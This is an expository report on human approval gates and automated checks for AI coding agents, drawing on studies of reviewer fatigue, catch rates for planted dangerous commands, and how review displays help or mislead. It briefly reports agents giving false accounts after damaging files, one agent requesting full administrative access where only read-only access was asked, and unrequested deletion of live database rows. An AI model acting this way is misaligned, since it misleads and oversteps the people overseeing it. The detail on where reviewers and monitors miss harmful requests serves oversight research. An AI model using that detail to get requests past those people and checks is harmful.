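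The blackout also violated the queue formulas' assumption that requests arrive independently. When a system that all the agents share has a problem, they may all send requests at once. If ten agents send a request in the same minute, the last of them waits 45 minutes, even if the reviewer has been idle all morning.

In the migration, the agent might have to take the live service offline for a few minutes to switch databases. If it asks for approval after taking the service offline and nobody answers, the request is refused by default and every customer stays locked out. The gate should therefore come before the agent takes the service offline. If a decision might be needed partway through, the company should authorise a safe fallback in advance, such as switching back to the old database. The problem is harder when an agent asks to cut off an intruder's access, because refusing by default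 lets the intruder stay in. In that case, a temporary block that a person can lift later may be better than a gate.

### Asking about less

Even if a company hired enough reviewers to avoid delays, asking them about every action might let more harm through. A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) suggests why. It uses 125 actions of the kind coding agents take, most chosen because they are hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and an AI model scored the rest. Every action above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

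That reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20 per cent. A low threshold therefore wears the reviewer out, while a high one lets dangerous actions through unreviewed. Turan tried every threshold to find the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviews before the decline starts | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
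|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows almost directly from the assumed decline, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody measured how real reviewers tire at this task. Without the decline, and with a missed catastrophe counted as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best policy on the same actions was to ask about nearly all of them. Which policy is better therefore depends on how quickly reviewers stop paying attention, which only experiments with people can settle.

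The figures of 64 and 72 per cent are not targets for a real team either. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas only four of the migration's 200 are serious enough for a gate. When most requests are harmless, the best share to ask about is presumably far lower. If the migration's reviewer followed the middle row and saw every action, the catch rate would fall to its 20 per cent floor at the 65th request, long before the deletion. With four requests, it would never start to fall. However, the simulated reviewer never recovers by taking a break, so the simulation may overstate the harm of frequent requests.

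Reviewers may check less under pressure even if they aren't tired. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer weighs each minute spent on one item against the delay it causes to everything behind it. It then makes sense to skip any item whose apparent chance of error is below

cost of review time / (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

As the queue grows, review time becomes scarcer and the threshold for reading a request rises. In one of the paper's examples, risky items become more common and add to the congestion, and the threshold climbs from an 11 per cent chance of error to 33 per cent. The reviewer then lets more requests through unread, even though more of them are dangerous. A high enough loss in the formula would keep the threshold low for the deletion, but only if the reviewer can recognise the deletion at a glance.

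### A company that doubled its code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence on what happens when AI outpaces its reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got merged into the company's code. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

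The average active developer's output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in their colleagues' output over the same months. They put the gain at about 1.5 times, most of which built up as developers used the tools more. The rest of the rise happened across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether AI caused it.

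The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment, so almost all the extra load went into silent approvals.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
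| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an automatic AI reviewer | About 19% | About 84% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement. Late in the period, the company also let some changes through with only AI review and automatic approval.

Among pull requests that got a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging before the surge, at least 114 hours at its peak, and still about 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the delay rose and then fell again. The company had regained its speed by sending work around the careful reviewers, who never got faster.

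Hiring more reviewers would only have delayed the overload. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, shows that if work grows by a constant percentage and the number of reviewers is otherwise fixed, doubling that number once delays the overload by as long as the work takes to double. At 30 per cent growth a year, the delay is 2.6 years. It would be about eight months if pull requests at this company kept growing as they did between early 2025 and April 2026. Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners who get less time per application search less and grant more patents.

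Yet the reduced human review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly over the period, and a developer's own share did not rise after they started using AI. Taken at face value, this suggests the lost review had not been preventing many problems.

This doesn't show that the gate was useless, because the company also replaced much of its human review with automated review, and the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. Programmers may also repair faulty code instead of undoing it, particularly when AI makes repairs easy. He and colleagues checked for this and found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same files, and they counted only fixes by the original author.

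The measure also misses faults that nobody has noticed yet, outages that ended without anyone undoing a change, and code that will be hard to maintain. Because it is a share of all pull requests, it can fall even when the number of failures affecting customers rises. The researchers estimate that the number of reversals per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8.

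The result is most useful for work that a team can undo. It fits the earlier estimate that a person's time is worth more than the errors they would catch in minor edits, and it suggests that automated review can take over much of that work without a sudden collapse. It is almost no help in judging a gate on deleting customer records, because a team can't revert that deletion, so a disastrous one would never appear in a count of reversals.

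### Older evidence on outside approval

Long before AI agents, many software companies sent each change for approval to a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote the change. *Streamlining change approval* summarises 2019 research by DORA, now a Google programme that studies how companies deliver software. Teams that needed outside approval delivered more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that fewer of their changes failed. It also found support for the idea that slow approval makes teams save up their work and release it in large batches, which are riskier.

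DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch faults early, and that boards focus on coordination and major business decisions. It also warns against putting every change through the same process, because reviewers then have no time for the ones that need careful thought. These findings rest on surveys of people who work in software. Companies with fragile systems may have been more likely to set up boards, which would make the boards look less effective than they were.

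A review by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, raised similar doubts. Failed technology changes accounted for a quarter of the serious incidents that harmed consumers and markets. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that advisory boards had approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes the regulator examined from 2019, and that some boards had rejected none. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that 3.8 per cent of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.5 per cent of emergency changes. The regulator thought firms might be more alert to risk in an emergency.

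A high approval rate alone is weak evidence about whether a review board is useful. A board that refuses nothing can still be useful if teams prepare more carefully because they expect its questions. Whether a board's refusals were right is hard to check, because nobody put the rejected changes into service to see how they would turn out.

He and colleagues' study is newer and more detailed than DORA's research, and it agrees with DORA's findings on speed. It also found that when AI multiplied the number of changes, even ordinary review by colleagues, the remedy DORA had recommended, became the bottleneck. The older research could not have found this.

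## What reviewers catch when they approve repeatedly

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show how many harmful requests got through, because nobody knows how many of the requests were harmful. Researchers can test for this by planting a request they know to be harmful and recording whether the reviewer refuses it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published a large test of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

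The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), and auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The drop in the catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent looks like approval fatigue. But fatigue can't be the main reason the rate is low, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Sending reviewers fewer requests might prevent the decline, but raising the initial 17 per cent would require a different change.

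The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose own files are at risk. But knowing that they were being evaluated probably made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points. Unless the timing was random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests when they saw the command may have included more people who click quickly.

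Anthropic also sells the check that did so well. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, found it entirely believable that auto mode works better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the commands.

The 89 per cent applies only to clearly dangerous commands. On the ordinary-looking actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, Claude Code's checker blocked 46 per cent of those the user hadn't authorised and 37 per cent of those the user had, a difference that could easily be chance. People may do better on such requests when the agent is working for them, since they know what they meant, an advantage the paid testers lacked.

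### What a person adds to the check

A company that already has an automatic check needs to know how many of the check's misses a reviewer would catch. In Anthropic's study, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of them (5 per cent). The testers would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

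The reviewer's catch rate affects whether the gate on deleting the old customer records is worth its cost. With an automatic check in place, the expected loss was $340 per deletion. A reviewer who catches 5 per cent of the harmful deletions that the check misses saves about $18, for a review that costs $10. That rate is based on only six refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent, which would make the gate worth between −$2 and $27 after the cost of the review. Without the check, a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of harmful deletions would save $272 for the same $10.

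A gate can therefore be worth having even with a poor reviewer, if the possible loss is large and there is no earlier check. A gate that follows a good check is worth much less, unless the reviewer does better than the testers did. Giving the reviewer five minutes with the row counts for both databases should help, but the study didn't test anything like that.

### Where people caught more

People caught far more in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1 per cent of those the task required.

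In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. The 20 who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45 per cent of the harmful requests and 8 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Study | Reviewers | Harmful or unrequested actions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 per session, often among dozens of requests | 13.6% |
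| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |

Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study probably caught a larger share of harmful requests because they met one every minute or two, so they expected the next one and kept looking. The requests weren't easier to recognise, as two-thirds of them looked harmless unless the reviewer knew about earlier steps, such as which data had gone into an attached file. The studies also differed in participants and tasks, so the table can't prove this explanation. But harmful requests are rare in real work, so a company that tests its reviewers with a sample in which half the requests are harmful will probably overestimate what they catch.

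Detection rates can also be low outside approval requests. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 8.6 per cent of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

Results from Yan's other two groups give some reason to doubt that asking people less often makes them stricter. In one group, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions itself and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent, slightly less than those who saw all 18.

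In the other group, people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When unrequested actions came up for approval, they approved 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among people who decided on every action and 46 per cent among those helped by the AI model. The comparison is imperfect, because Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment, and participants saw only the requests triggered by their own rules. Eighteen actions are also too few to show much fatigue, so the study provides little evidence about what happens after the fiftieth request.

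### Why a rejection rate is not a catch rate

Anthropic reports that, in everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of its plans. In March, it had put the approval rate for single requests at 93 per cent, though the two approval rates may not cover the same users or kinds of request.

It is tempting to conclude that people examine plans and wave commands through. But the rejection rate mixes two things:

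rejection rate = h × d + (1 − h) × f

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the catch rate and f is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer rejects. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who catches every harmful request and rejects 2.9 per cent of the harmless ones has the same 3 per cent rejection rate as a reviewer who catches no harmful requests and rejects 3 per cent of the harmless ones. When harm is this rare, the rejection rate is almost useless for estimating d.

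The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans has the same problem, because people may reject a plan out of preference. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A user may reject a migration plan because they want a different table layout, yet have no opinion about the commands that create the tables. The high rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a plan that deletes the old records before comparing the row counts.

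The 3 per cent also excludes requests that users have chosen not to see. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. This may be the more damaging effect of approval fatigue, because reviewers can't catch a harmful request they never see.

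*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved automatic approval of every action. Some users had accepted that risk to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how much more often damage occurs without approval requests.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. The gap is only suggestive, because an AI model graded the harm and users who kept manual approval may have chosen it because their work was riskier.

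### Habituation or earned trust

Reviewers of agent-written code also become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects.

The researchers sorted the reviews by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' code at the time. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the least experienced tenth to 42.4 per cent in the most experienced. Formal requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent, and comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's record, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent.

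Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. The rival explanation is that the agents improved and reviewers were right to trust them more. Their evidence separates the two less well than it first appears to:

- Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, but better agents would have produced the same contrast.
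- A reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did. That counts against improvement through new releases. But experience and date rise together for every reviewer, and the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, so they are hard to separate. Some reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks, which would improve the code as they gained experience.
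- Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer who finds less wrong has less to write.

The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which more likely reflects a backlog than slower reading. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, so the question remains open. Even the most experienced tenth of reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests they reviewed, so "rubber-stamping" would be too strong a word.

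Other evidence gives some support for earned trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on the company's own hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, though Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Over the same period, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. At the company that doubled its code output, reviewers approved far more changes without comment, yet the share of changes that undid earlier ones didn't rise.

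Better agents can't explain the decline among Anthropic's paid testers, however, because the planted command was clearly dangerous whenever it appeared. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, a third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions until the requests began to look alike: "So after that, I stopped caring."

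Both explanations can hold for the same person. A reviewer may correctly judge that the agent has improved but still be wrong to stop reading its requests. Fifty harmless requests in a row support 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 6 per cent of such requests are harmful. The deletion gate would be worth keeping even if the harmful share were far lower.

Salerno and colleagues therefore warn about systems that learn from past approvals which requests to stop showing. If the user approved those requests because they were tired or in a hurry, the system will treat the approvals as preferences.

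### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop.

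Anthropic interprets the two trends as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The product requires approval by default, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet. The trends are also separate averages, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt.

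Users seem to interrupt agents mostly to manage the work rather than to prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. The other common reasons were that the user had enough help already, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but preventing a harmful action wasn't a common reason by itself.

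A reviewer's ability to interrupt also depends on how fast the agent acts and how long it runs. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and in the study of 400,000 sessions each instruction led to about ten actions on average. Together these figures suggest very roughly one action every four or five seconds, which leaves little time to stop a bad one. About one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, and few people are likely to watch a turn that long from start to finish.

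Interrupting can therefore replace approval for reversible work such as copying tables, where stopping the agent after one bad copy prevents ten more, but the deletion and the customer email still need approval gates.

A user can choose different methods for different actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, again in Claude's judgement. If an agent asked only about those, the user would see about one request for every 125 actions. The user would reach 50 requests, the point at which the testers' catch rate had fallen to about 5 per cent, after more than 6,000 actions.

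### Which requests still get scrutiny

Reviewers probably pay the most attention to plans, since they send them back so often. For single actions, their attention depends a lot on whether the request names a consequence they recognise. Yan's results show this for the 34 people who approved every action.

| Action that the user hadn't asked for | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |
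| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Add $12 of travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |

With so few people, only the phone call's approval rate clearly differs from the rest. Nearly everyone allowed the call because it looked helpful, cost nothing and fitted the trip. Most people refused the actions that spent money, exposed information or deleted something, but a third approved a permanent deletion that nobody had requested.

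The programmers in Salerno and colleagues' survey report similar priorities. About 77 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent at requests they didn't expect. They may be overstating how careful they are. Nearly half also said they read permission requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with paid testers catching one dangerous command in seven, even allowing for the differences between the two groups.

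Reviewers are most likely to miss a bad request when it resembles the previous fifty or seems to be exactly what the user asked for. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked it. A reviewer expecting a request for billing access could easily have approved the role.

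In the migration, a reviewer will probably read the customer email because its effect is obvious. The request for wider access needs more care, since it may appear as one unfamiliar role name in the middle of a job that clearly requires some access.

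## Giving reviewers the information, time and authority to refuse

Even an alert reviewer learns almost nothing from an unfamiliar role name. To refuse the right requests, a reviewer needs to see what an action will do, have enough time to check it, and be free to say no. A company can arrange all of this, but some obvious ways of doing so make reviewers more confident without helping them catch more bad requests.

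### Requests that hide the effect

Of the 290 reports of file damage and related weaknesses in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved an approval request that didn't show what the action would do. In one, a user asked the coding agent Codex to replace a single word in a file. The change would have fitted on one line, but the request displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched the file for the result. The request also included an option to stop asking about the editing command in future.

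Short requests can hide even more. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. A command that builds a program may also run code from an outside component, which could read the user's private keys. The command looks the same whether or not the component is malicious, so a reviewer can't detect the problem by reading the command more carefully.

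The agent's own account is a poor basis for a reviewer's decision. Among reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent and gave a false account in 11 per cent. One agent reported no problems just after erasing a file.

YoloFS is a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It shows the user which files were changed, deleted or renamed instead of a list of commands. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents that could see these effects corrected the damage themselves in eight. In the other three, the damage stayed on hold, where a user could still reject it, though a user might not. Rejecting changes can't undo an agent's reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks before it allows access to sensitive files.

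Similarly, before asking for approval to delete database records, a separate program can count the records that match the command's conditions without deleting any. If the command names the wrong database, the reviewer will see that database's name and count, and may notice the mistake.

### Checks that miss the fault

Reviewers can have everything they need on screen and still look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. Participants asked a coding agent to write a function, ran a set of automatic checks and handed the code over when they were satisfied. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden fault in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

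Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent, though the share ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.3 when they had fixed the fault and 4.1 when they hadn't, so a company will learn very little by asking its reviewers whether they feel sure.

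Most participants did check. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes. A reviewer at an approval gate only has to recognise a fault, not repair it, so the figure closest to a catch rate is 32 out of 71, or 45 per cent. This probably overstates the catch rate in real work, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault of some kind.

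The biggest loss came when people chose what to check. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing one charge with an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. People who had thought of the refund test had little left to do.

Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Self-described beginners in the programming language fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For the migration, a reviewer who knows the customer database may therefore be a better choice than one who knows the agent.

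After three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed, and the share of faults they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. One participant said afterwards that the results had made them suspect a trap, so some of the gain may not carry over to ordinary work. Seeing a failure also seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

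Experienced programmers rely on passing checks too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 developers described how they supervise coding agents. One shortcut they had adopted was treating test results as a guarantee of correct code. That is sensible when the tests cover what matters, but in the migration, the row counts could match even if 300 phone numbers were blank.

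### Explanations that raise confidence

A natural response is to give the reviewer a better explanation of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

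The first study used the ordinary record. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The record was long and repetitive, and several people who doubted the agent's method decided not to pursue their doubts.

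The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is uncertain, but participants' explanations are consistent with it. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price.

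For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links into the full record. People who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this display, compared with 271 using the ordinary record. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 per cent. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct ones. People's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

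The study had only 12 participants, so it may have missed a modest improvement. Participants could also use the web freely, and some did the whole task themselves, which may have evened out the results. A plausible reason for the extra confidence is that the display showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if that record was wrong.

### A poor request and a good one

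Suppose the migration has reached the deletion of the old records. A poor request might look like this:

> The agent wants to run: psql crm_old -f cleanup_final.sql
>
> Approve / Always approve / Refuse

The reviewer can see a database name and a file name. To find out what the file does, they have to open it, and to find out whether deleting anything is safe, they have to investigate the migration themselves. A better request does that work first:

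> Approving this request will permanently delete all 412,306 customer records from the old database, crm_old. There is no backup. Of these, 412,006 have a match in the new database, and the other 300 are in the new database's table of rejected records. A comparison just before the switch found no differences in the matched records. You can test this by opening any customer in both databases and comparing the last order. Scanned contracts, which are stored outside both databases, were not checked. The monthly invoice program still uses the old database and last read it on 1 June. If you refuse or don't answer, nothing changes. Keeping the old records costs about $40 a month. Only the head of operations can approve.

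The second request gives the head of operations a reason to refuse, because the invoice program still depends on the old database and will fail at the end of the month. The same person could review the first request just as carefully and approve it.

The line on what nobody has checked serves the same purpose as the assumptions in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display, which participants liked and sometimes used to find errors. The suggested test is included because so many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants checked something irrelevant. There are no ticks and no statement that the migration succeeded. Software that the agent can't change should take the counts and the list of programs from the databases and their access logs, because an agent that has misunderstood the job may also describe it wrongly.

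Nobody has tested this request. A fuller request could simply reassure reviewers, as the new display seems to have done, so a company should test it with planted errors before relying on it.

Four of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study also wanted an option besides "accept" or "reject" when the agent asked for approval. A useful third option here would be "move the invoice program first, then ask again".

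### About a minute to decide

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar and had followed its rules for self-defence. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had failed.

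The Patriot's operators worked from the computers' conclusions, which MIT Technology Review describes as a variety of icons on a screen. An icon shows how the computer has classified an object but not how good the match is, and in this case the match was poor. The RAF's Board of Inquiry, in a summary published by the Ministry of Defence, found that the computer used generic missile criteria that should have been much narrower, given what Iraq was known to have. The crew also had little chance of getting a second opinion. According to FlightGlobal, vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so it was operating on its own.

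The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The Board's account suggests that the system wouldn't have fired without their decision. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which made firing the default in practice. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

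They understandably didn't wait. The battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before, and if the icon was correct, a missile was about to hit them. This is a harder problem than the migration, where a reviewer can wait an hour with almost no risk.

In a separate incident during the invasion, a Patriot battery shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In another, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American aircraft, whose pilot bombed the radar in response. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18 per cent. That fits Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, which reports that the batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles as well as the two aircraft. The figure leaves out every friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone, so it doesn't measure how often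 they failed to recognise one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. But a person did make that decision in the Tornado case, so a larger role is only part of the remedy. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the operators' skills in tracking other aircraft atrophy. Giving the same crew a larger role, with the same icons and training, would probably have changed little.

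### What extra minutes are worth

Time helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn something. The Patriot crew would have learned something just by waiting, because the aircraft was about to turn. But the head of operations has to check, for example by opening a few customer records in both databases.

By the earlier figures, five more minutes reviewing the deletion would need to raise the catch rate by only half a percentage point to be worthwhile, or by about three points if an automatic check runs first.

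It is uncertain whether longer reviews catch more faults. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. But people who found a fault then had to repair it, so part of the extra time came after they had found it. The successful attempts also had longer stretches without typing, which is more telling because it would fit people stopping to read and think.

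Removing time pressure therefore seems better than forcing reviewers to wait. A bored reviewer could spend a compulsory five-minute delay doing something else. If the gate has no countdown and keeps the records until someone approves the deletion, the reviewer can take as long as the evidence requires. The company should also schedule the deletion for a day when nothing else depends on it, because a reviewer who is holding up a product launch is under pressure to decide quickly even if the software sets no deadline.

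### Authority on paper and in practice

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these needs into law for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. How far these measures go depends on the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

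Under a matching duty in Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The two articles cover information and authority quite well, but neither sets a minimum time for a decision. A regulator could still reasonably argue that a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each case isn't overseeing the system effectively.

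The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that sorts job applications would probably count as high-risk, but a database migration normally wouldn't.

A legal right to refuse can be of little use to reviewers who face a manager's deadline or are ranked by how fast they answer, because only a refusal has a downside for them. A company can reduce this pressure to approve by letting a refusal stand unless a named senior person overrules it in writing. The reviewer then doesn't have to win an argument, and a senior person who overrules the refusal is responsible for the deletion.

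The software also has to block any action the reviewer refuses. Otherwise the gate is only what Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the agent remains able to act.

### Whether people can do the job

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people can't perform the role these policies give them. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and can't reliably tell the two apart. He also argued that having an overseer makes a faulty system look safe and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for it. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their planned oversight works before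 they adopt it, and letting the public review that case.

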